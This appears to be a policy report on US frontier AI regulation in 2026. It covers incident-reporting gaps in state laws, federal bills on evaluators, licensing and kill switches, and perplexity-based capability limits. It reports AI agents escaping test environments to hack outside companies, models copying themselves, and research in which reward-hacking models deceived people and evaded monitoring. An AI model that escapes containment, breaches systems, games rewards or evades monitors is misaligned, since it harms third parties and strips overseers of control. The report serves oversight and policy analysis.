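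Constantin points out that OpenAI defines serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" is an improvement on SB 53, because a developer would not have to wait for an injury before reporting. The definition would cover the Hugging Face incident and probably the cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems. But it would not cover a model that copied itself across OpenAI's own computers, or one that shut down another company's service without touching confidential data.

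California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need an incident report to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to provide information, at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that his department is monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, so outsiders such as the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has made a separate allegation about OpenAI's Astra models, have to persuade his office to take up a complaint.

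A subpoena can obtain much more than the short description that SB 53 requires. But this one came about two months after the incident, and Bonta knew what to investigate because OpenAI had already told the public. An investigation therefore cannot replace a reporting duty, which has to alert officials to incidents they don't yet know about.

### The proposed amendments

SB 53's definition of an incident remained in place after the deadline for signing California's 2026 bills, which was 30 September according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Leathley's *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (2026) describes an October hearing at which legislators returned to the subject and questioned company executives and experts. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53, told them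 that the law may have made Californians "somewhat safer, but certainly not safe".

On 18 November, Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and a state power to shut down AI in an emergency (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). Some of these ideas were in the bill he had vetoed, and its author, Scott Wiener, welcomed his support. Newsom called the veto "the right decision at the time" (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, republished from CalMatters).

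On 7 December, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would amend SB 53. The legislature can begin considering it in January 2027.

| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes like those of summer 2026 | Not covered, according to the state | Covered |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Toll that makes a risk catastrophic | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | One death or serious injury |
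| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million a year | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Outside oversight | None required | Evaluators assigned by the state and based inside large developers |
| Emergency powers | None for OES | OES can order a developer to contain an incident or disclose information about it |

The lower death threshold has attracted the most attention, but it would not have made the Hugging Face incident reportable, because nobody was reported hurt. The new coverage of cases in which a developer loses control of a model would have. The lower threshold would widen the meaning of catastrophic risk throughout the law, so developers might have to assess many more dangers in their frameworks. Legislators could avoid this by changing only the definition of an incident and not that of catastrophic risk.

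Measuring a developer's size by its research spending makes sense because it covers well-funded laboratories without revenue. The one-hour deadline is realistic for calling the police about an obvious danger, but engineers may need longer to establish that a danger exists. The bill should therefore start the hour only when the developer has good reason to believe that lives are at risk.

The bill could also conflict with a federal draft that would override some state laws on AI development (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026).

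### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed laws modelled largely on SB 53. In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), John Bailey compares the three laws and considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This speed of change is a good reason to let developers choose their own test methods, but a reporting duty still needs a definition of an incident, and California's proved too narrow within seven months.

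| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Reportable incidents | Four kinds, three of which require actual harm | Similar to California's | Similar to California's |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the other two states' laws. A similar accident in 2027 might therefore go unreported in all three states. The shorter deadlines would make no difference, because a deadline applies only once an event counts as an incident. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the states coordinated their laws. Coordination saves developers from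 following three different systems, but it also leaves the same gap in all three laws.

California's reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident. According to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026), Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill, described its deadline as 72 hours after an incident occurs. Taken literally, this could put a developer in breach before it knew about the incident, since hidden misbehaviour by a model can take weeks to find. Reports in Illinois go to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general, so the official who can sue learns of an incident at the same time as the agency that responds to it.

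Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. The auditor must check whether the developer substantially complies with the law and whether its internal controls work. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report.

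This goes further than the White House accord of September 2026, which does not provide for publication. An auditor could also discover an incident that a developer failed to report, but would have no reason to object if the developer did not disclose an escape that the definition does not cover. As under the accord, a company whose own standards are low could pass an audit more easily.

New York's legislature originally included audits too. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the state removed them after months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence. California had dropped its audits in a similar way. Illinois kept them despite heavy lobbying, so its first results should show whether the cost the industry feared is real. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts follow the same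 general model of published frameworks. Legislators there could wait for Illinois's results before deciding on audits.

### A better reporting rule

A reporting rule limited to actual harm misses much of the most useful evidence. Whether an escaped model hurts anybody may depend on luck, such as which systems it reaches, but the fault that let it out is the same either way. Developers and officials can learn as much from a harmless escape as from a harmful one, and they can learn it in time to prevent harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons for AI from nine safety-critical industries and considers near misses among other subjects. In US aviation, for example, pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and so cannot punish the pilots.

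The triggers for a report should be facts that an engineer can establish quickly. SB 53's fourth kind of incident depends on a judgement about whether the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased, and honest experts may disagree about that. A clearer rule would require a report whenever a model enters a system without permission or leaves its test environment, when anyone steals a frontier model's weights, or when a model disables or deceives its monitors outside a test for such behaviour. This rule would cover the Hugging Face incident and the stolen weights and altered logs in the examples above, whatever the outcome.

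Such a rule could produce too many reports if it also covered every failed attempt, since a model in training may try something forbidden thousands of times and be stopped each time. Developers could report totals of these attempts every three months, with the summaries they already send to OES, and file individual reports only when a model or a thief gets past a barrier. According to CalMatters, companies disclosed dozens of cases of lost control in the second half of 2026, few enough that a small team could read each report carefully.

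A good system would also let developers report an incident first and explain its cause later. A developer can usually say within a day or two what happened and whether it is still happening, but finding the cause may take weeks. SB 53 gives developers 15 days, which is longer than necessary for a report that need only contain a short description. The law already lets them amend a report later, so a shorter first deadline would not force them to guess at the cause.

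Developers will write more openly if their reports stay confidential, and a public description of an unrepaired flaw could help attackers. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law for such reasons. From January 2027, OES must produce a yearly report with anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. If the state's interpretation holds, the first report could leave out the best-known AI accident of 2026. Yearly totals are of little use to another developer with the same weakness. Once a developer has repaired a flaw, OES could send the others a short account of its cause without naming the company, although with so few frontier developers, some readers will guess which one it was.

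Confidentiality should not prevent victims from learning about an incident. SB 53 requires developers to notify authorities but does not mention notifying the organisations whose systems a model has entered. Data breach laws may fill part of this gap. An affected organisation can also use the public reporting channel, but OES can choose whether to review those reports. It should have to review reports from organisations that believe a model has attacked them.

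In their Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer and colleagues say that how California sorts incident information is one of the early choices that will shape its system for years. The state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) needs people who can tell within hours whether a report describes stolen model weights, which require an immediate response, or a contained fault that only needs to be recorded for later statistics. The office has experience handling emergencies and runs the state's cybersecurity centre, whose web page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, describes developers' duties under SB 53. It has also hired at least one AI policy researcher, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report.

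OES also needs to be able to ask developers questions. Singer and colleagues conclude that California must get enough information about serious incidents, but SB 53's incident-reporting rules only require OES to review what developers send. A developer can comply with a few uninformative sentences. AB 1's power to order disclosure would help, and OES could use it for routine follow-up questions if the legislature did not limit it to emergencies.

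From January 2027, three states will receive reports about largely the same companies. SB 53 lets OES pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not expressly mention other states' regulators. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sharing reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. With a common form, a developer could send the same facts to each state at once, and officials could see whether separate reports described the same fault. OES may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict.

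## The 2026 bills before the US Congress

The United States has no federal law like the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, but by early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ over who does the testing and whether a developer needs permission to release a model. None would override stronger state laws, although earlier drafts that year would have.

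### From the June draft to December

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June, two days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary model reviews. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined in releasing the 269-page draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It contained rules for frontier developers, a voluntary federal testing programme, a study of content moderation and a duty to disclose mass layoffs linked to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups all found reasons to oppose it.

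On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. This was seven weeks after the draft, a pace that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls fast for Congress on any subject. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

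The Senate worked on its own text. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. The draft would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The senators were also debating a duty of care, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Under this duty, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. California's vetoed SB 1047 had contained a similar duty. A month later, Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that a deal still seemed a long way off on a reported bill by John Thune,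 the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

Anthropic also drafted a bill and circulated it to lawmakers, and *Politico* published it in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. If so, Anthropic had retreated from its June proposal to let the government block models.

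On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act. The same day, three other House members outlined the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act and published a discussion draft about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

### The three proposals compared

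The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts both rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that assess developers. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the government would license IVOs.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | Draft SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
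| Who tests | IVOs | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No approval and no binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Compliance with government safety standards |
| Power to stop a model | The government can block dangerous models | The government can refuse approval | The commerce secretary can block a release and issue emergency halting orders |

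All three proposals concern only the most advanced models. The June draft also used a revenue threshold of $500 million, the same figure as California's SB 53. The July version of the FRONTIER Act divided companies into frontier, large and very large developers, with more duties for the larger ones. According to *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), every frontier developer would have to publish a report by the time it deployed a new or substantially changed model. The report would cover the model's abilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including from internal use. Only very large developers would need an IVO.

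The July bill allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost up to $30 million. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report any of four kinds of critical safety incident. When it appeared, its Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited a model that had escaped from its developer's test environment that week. She said in a release from Trahan's office that such an incident shouldn't "stay behind closed doors". California's view was that its own law did not cover the Hugging Face attack, so a federal law that copied its wording might not cover the kind of incident Houchin cited.

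The SAFE AI Act would also require incident reports and safety frameworks. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it includes civil penalties and an emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills. It is the only one that would let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities.

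Schiff's bill is the closest to the licensing schemes of 2023. In September he had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law requiring them at every such company (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The bill would change current practice less than it seems to. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the Trump administration's steps since April already amount to a licensing regime, even though the June order disclaims one.

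### A model that fails a cyberattack test

Suppose that each bill is fully in force and a developer finishes a model on 1 March. It plans to have its engineers start using the model on 15 March and to release it publicly on 1 May. On 10 March, testers tell the model to take over a simulated company network with active defences. The model succeeds in six of ten attempts, even with the safeguards that customers would get.

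Under the revised FRONTIER Act, an IVO could discover the problem, but the developer would not need anyone's approval, so the release would go ahead on 1 May unless the government stepped in. Under the June draft, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block deployment if an IVO found a product too dangerous, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article that supports the draft. Judges can issue temporary orders within days, but the attorney general would have to learn of the danger first. The draft required IVOs to report to CAISI at least twice a year, so an IVO that did only the minimum might not report a March result until September, four months after the release. Congress could avoid this delay by requiring IVOs to report alarming results immediately.

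Under the MONITOR Act, an IVO would also do the testing, but the developer could not release the model until the government approved it, so officials would not need to win a court case before 1 May. The developer could improve the safeguards and try again, and would bear the cost of any delay. Because the approval requirement applies to release, the engineers could still use the model internally from 15 March.

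Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test the model before its internal use and again before its release. They would know the first result before the engineers started using the model, and almost seven weeks before the planned release. The developer could not lawfully release a model that fell short of the government's safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block its release.

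If officials are slow to act, a model would reach the public under the FRONTIER Act but stay unreleased under the MONITOR Act. This difference matters most for open-weight models, because a court order is useless once the developer has published the weights.

Each bill would also need a clear definition of failure. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often an attack succeeds. If the rules did not set the number of attempts and the highest acceptable success rate in advance, the developer and the government could argue for months over whether a result counted as a failure.

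### Liability in the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a model broke out of a test and damaged another company's systems, that company could seek compensation from the developer. None of the state laws on incident reporting creates this liability.

Liability gives developers a reason to prevent accidents that regulators haven't anticipated. It also doesn't require a large government staff, because victims bring the cases. Khan, who reviewed OpenAI's proposal for a federal law in June, argued that liability for severe harm would create consequences for breaching the other duties, but that turning the principle into a workable standard was the hard part.

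In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must show that the developer was careless, but most of the evidence is on the developer's computers. A rule that made the developer pay regardless of its precautions would be easier for victims to use, but careful developers would pay for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented. A compromise would be to presume carelessness and let the developer rebut it with its test records, which would also encourage developers to keep good records.

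Compensation also has limits, because no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people. If a criminal tells a model to attack a hospital, the model is doing what its user intended, so a rule about unintended actions might not help the hospital.

### State laws

The June draft included a three-year preemption, or federal override, of state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that this could include three state laws on frontier developers. If the override had begun in early 2027 and covered Illinois, the state could not have started its yearly audits in 2028 as planned.

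The July bill would also have displaced state laws, but state attorneys general could have opted in to receive incident reports and to sue for the federal penalties.

Supporters of preemption can point out that a model is the same product in every state. Fifty sets of rules would cost more to follow than one, and a single large state could in effect set policy for the whole country. The federal government also has better access to intelligence about foreign hackers and weapons programmes. The political argument is that companies may accept stricter federal rules in exchange for relief from state ones.

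The existing laws provide little evidence of a burdensome patchwork, because New York and Illinois largely copied California's definitions, and a developer can meet all three reporting deadlines by following the shortest. Conflicts could arise later. For example, if Congress passed the MONITOR Act and California gained the emergency shutdown power Governor Newsom has proposed, the state could order a developer to switch off a model the federal government had approved.

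Opponents object that the federal rules might be weaker than the state rules they would replace. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed by then, but concludes that it would do more harm than good because it overrides state laws. On 16 September, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding standards set by the government and a federal minimum that states can exceed (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026).

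Some Republicans also dislike preemption. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter", the Washington Examiner reported in June. Maloy, who represents Utah, said the SAFE AI Act lets her state set its own safeguards, and Jacobs called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling". None of the three December proposals includes preemption, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable political shift. The summer's accidents probably contributed to the shift by making it harder to argue for suspending the country's only frontier safety laws.

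Keeping state laws is the better choice until the federal regulator exists. Congress could reconsider once federal rules are working, and could then override a state duty only where an equivalent federal one is in force. Even a federal minimum needs careful drafting, because the stronger of two rules is not always obvious. For example, a state might require reports within 24 hours but cover few kinds of incident, while the federal law allows 72 hours and covers many.

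### Private verifiers or government testers

The Washington Examiner's opinion article argues for private IVOs on the grounds that good tests for catastrophic risks do not exist yet, and that competing organisations might invent them faster than a single agency. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, which supports this approach, made a similar case in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. He argued that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology, but that a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes could.

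The government would still set the standard that IVOs apply. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms the June draft defines. Without such a standard, an IVO could win business by asking less of developers than its competitors.

The market would also be very small. There are roughly five frontier developers, so an IVO might get most of its income from one client and would be reluctant to tell that client to cancel a product. The July bill required the regulator to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding transparency. Having the regulator choose each developer's IVO and pay it from an industry-wide fee would help more, because a strict IVO would then not risk losing its client.

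Government evaluators do not depend on developers for income, and Congress could afford them. Placing ten evaluators at each of five companies, at $300,000 per evaluator a year, would cost $15 million a year. That is more than CAISI's current budget but much less than the $100 million a year that the June draft would have authorised for the centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

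Recruiting evaluators and keeping them independent are harder, as CAISI's experience shows. A future administration could pressure evaluators to approve a favoured company's model or to find fault with a model from a company that criticises it.

Government testers are better placed to test for hacking and weapons risks, because some of the relevant information is classified. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) are more useful where methods are unsettled, such as in testing whether a model deceives its developer. Congress could have officials repeat a random sample of the IVOs' tests, which would show which IVOs were too lenient.

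### A new regulator and an 18-month wait

Each of the three bills would give a great deal of work to an office that has not yet been set up. The July FRONTIER Act shows how easily drafters can neglect setting up the office. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong post, points out that the bill created the position of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in one line of its definitions section. The bill made the Under Secretary responsible for writing minimum requirements for safety frameworks, licensing and overseeing IVOs, setting minimum requirements for their assessments, and handling applications.

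The commerce secretary would have appointed the under secretary. This would have been quicker than the Senate confirmation that under secretaries normally need, but it would have made the regulator more dependent on one politician. Funding is also uncertain, because when Congress authorises $100 million for an agency, it only permits the spending, and must also appropriate the money before the agency receives it.

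The secretary's emergency power would begin almost immediately after the SAFE AI Act became law, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, they would begin around 1 September 2028. The best reason for this delay is that a new office needs time to hire staff and write rules, but Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. Models have become better at hacking so quickly that rules based on the dangers of early 2027 could be outdated before they took effect.

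The emergency power would only partly fill the gap. In the cyberattack test example, the secretary could halt the model during the waiting period, but the company would not yet have to host a government evaluator who could discover the danger. Officials would have to rely on voluntary tests, the auditors hired under the White House accord, reports under state laws, or a whistleblower. Keeping the state laws therefore matters most during these 18 months.

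Congress could also have the simpler duties take effect sooner. Large developers already publish frameworks and file incident reports under California law, so they could send the same documents to the federal government within perhaps 90 days. Evaluators could begin work at the two or three most advanced developers while officials are still writing the full standards. Licensing IVOs could reasonably take longer, because a hastily approved IVO might give the public false confidence.

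### Votes in the next Congress

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the new Congress, which should help the three proposals, since Democrats lead all of them. In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill between the election and January.

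A Democratic majority would not be enough to enact the bills. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. Trump could also veto a bill, and Congress can override a veto only by a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The sponsors therefore need either the president's consent or many Republican votes.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with support from both parties, though Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had several Republican sponsors. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, but Trahan says they are still talking. The MONITOR Act may face the most resistance from the White House, because Trump's June order explicitly ruled out using its review procedure as a licensing requirement. But his administration has already restricted models under other powers, so it may object less to control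 over releases than to limits on its own discretion.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, call the prospects for federal legislation within a few months "grim" but far from hopeless. They think states may offer the best chance of fast action. Xavier Becerra, California's governor-elect, has promised to work with the legislature from January on the stricter rules that Newsom proposed in November. If California acts first, companies that now resist federal rules may come to prefer them, but would probably ask for preemption of state laws in return.

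### The AI Kill Switch Act

A narrower bill could be easier to pass. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability. In October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

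The requirement is feasible for hosted models, as Anthropic showed when it disabled two of its own models in June. The ability to throttle a model is also useful, because many businesses may depend on the model and shutting it down suddenly could itself cause damage.

But a kill switch works only after somebody has noticed the danger, and the bill does not set up testing like that in the December proposals. The imagined model could go on sale on 1 May, and the department might learn of its abilities only from an attack. A shutdown order would also not reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model, or a model that had copied itself to computers outside its developer's control. The Kill Switch Act would therefore work best alongside one of the larger bills. If Congress passed it alone, the Act should at least require developers to practise a shutdown regularly, including on models that only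 their own staff use.

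## Proposals to limit the growth of AI capabilities

Of the three main bills before Congress, only the SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. In 2026, leaders and employees of AI companies proposed similar limits. OpenAI and Anthropic both want to slow down if safety work falls behind, but they disagree about how to measure a model's progress.

### From "Pacing the Frontier" to a proposed limit

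In June 2026 Anthropic called for a global agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). It warned that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Each model could help build a more capable successor, perhaps faster than people could check the results.

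On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). These tools would make it possible to slow down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but the employees did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

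The list had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. The total soon passed 1,300. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, names OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as a signatory.

The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

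Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their argument that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. On this view, solving alignment alone would not justify removing the limits.

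According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. It says only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

### How perplexity works

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Pachocki had made the case for it eight days earlier. The score describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token. For each token in a test text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

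perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

If the average loss falls from 0.50 to 0.45, perplexity falls from about 1.65 to 1.57. A perplexity of 1.65 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 1.65 equally likely tokens. The probability it typically gives to the correct token (the geometric mean) rises from 61% to 64%.

The result depends on the test text. Routine computer code is easier to predict than a poem, and a model may have memorised text it saw during training. The result also depends on the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* found that a code file of 2,888 characters becomes 681 tokens for GPT-5 models but 1,178 with Claude's newest tokenizer. The table assumes that two models predict this file equally well, with a total loss of 600 each.

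| | GPT-5 tokenizer | Newest Claude tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 681 | 1,178 |
| Average loss per token | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Perplexity | 2.41 | 1.66 |
| Average loss per character | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The second model looks much better only because its total loss is spread over more tokens. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, gives this as one reason not to base limits on perplexity. Developers could solve this by reporting loss per character, but they would still have to agree on a test text, and any choice would favour models that are good at that kind of writing.

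### OpenAI's loss record

With the proposal, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledges that the figures help competitors but considers shared safety measures more urgent. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

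The loss fell very unevenly. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training and the switch to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

In their analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. It would take 2.7 years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the later rate. Developers that wanted to set a limit in this range would therefore have little time to negotiate.

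The second line covers less than a year, so the new rate may not last. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. OpenAI may not have corrected for the tokenizer change it made with GPT-4o in 2024, but that change came too early to explain an acceleration in 2026.

### Anthropic's reply

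Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, developers can easily game it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The table illustrates the first problem with figures from Kaplan's reply, as reported by Sina Finance. The capability scores come from an index Anthropic uses internally.

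| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that no model's loss may fall below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Developers could easily game such a rule because they benefit from a bad score. For example, a developer could leave most code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later. The base model would do badly on a test made of code and stay within the limit, while the finished model might program as well as it would have otherwise.

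The third problem could make a limit on loss harmful. In reinforcement learning, a model learns whatever earns a reward, which can include cheating. Sina Finance cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and evade monitoring. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, shares part of this concern and warns in *An Alien Mind* that a model trained hard enough on very difficult goals can learn to bend its apparently aligned thoughts to reach them.

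A limit on pretraining loss could still help keep models monitorable, even though it would not cap their total ability. Developers monitor reasoning models partly by reading their written reasoning. Pachocki reports in the same essay that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter even without written reasoning. Perplexity tracks this ability, since written reasoning does not improve the score.

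According to Kaplan, Pachocki proposed limits based on loss and other measurements, so the two companies' positions are closer than they appear in the debate. A sensible rule would require testing both the base model and the finished one.

### Whether capability can be measured

Critics also question whether a single scale of intelligence exists. Brock (2026) argues in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. This is a serious problem for limits on AI "relative to people", because a model can be far better than any person at finding software flaws and worse than most at another task. Pachocki himself wrote in September that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence.

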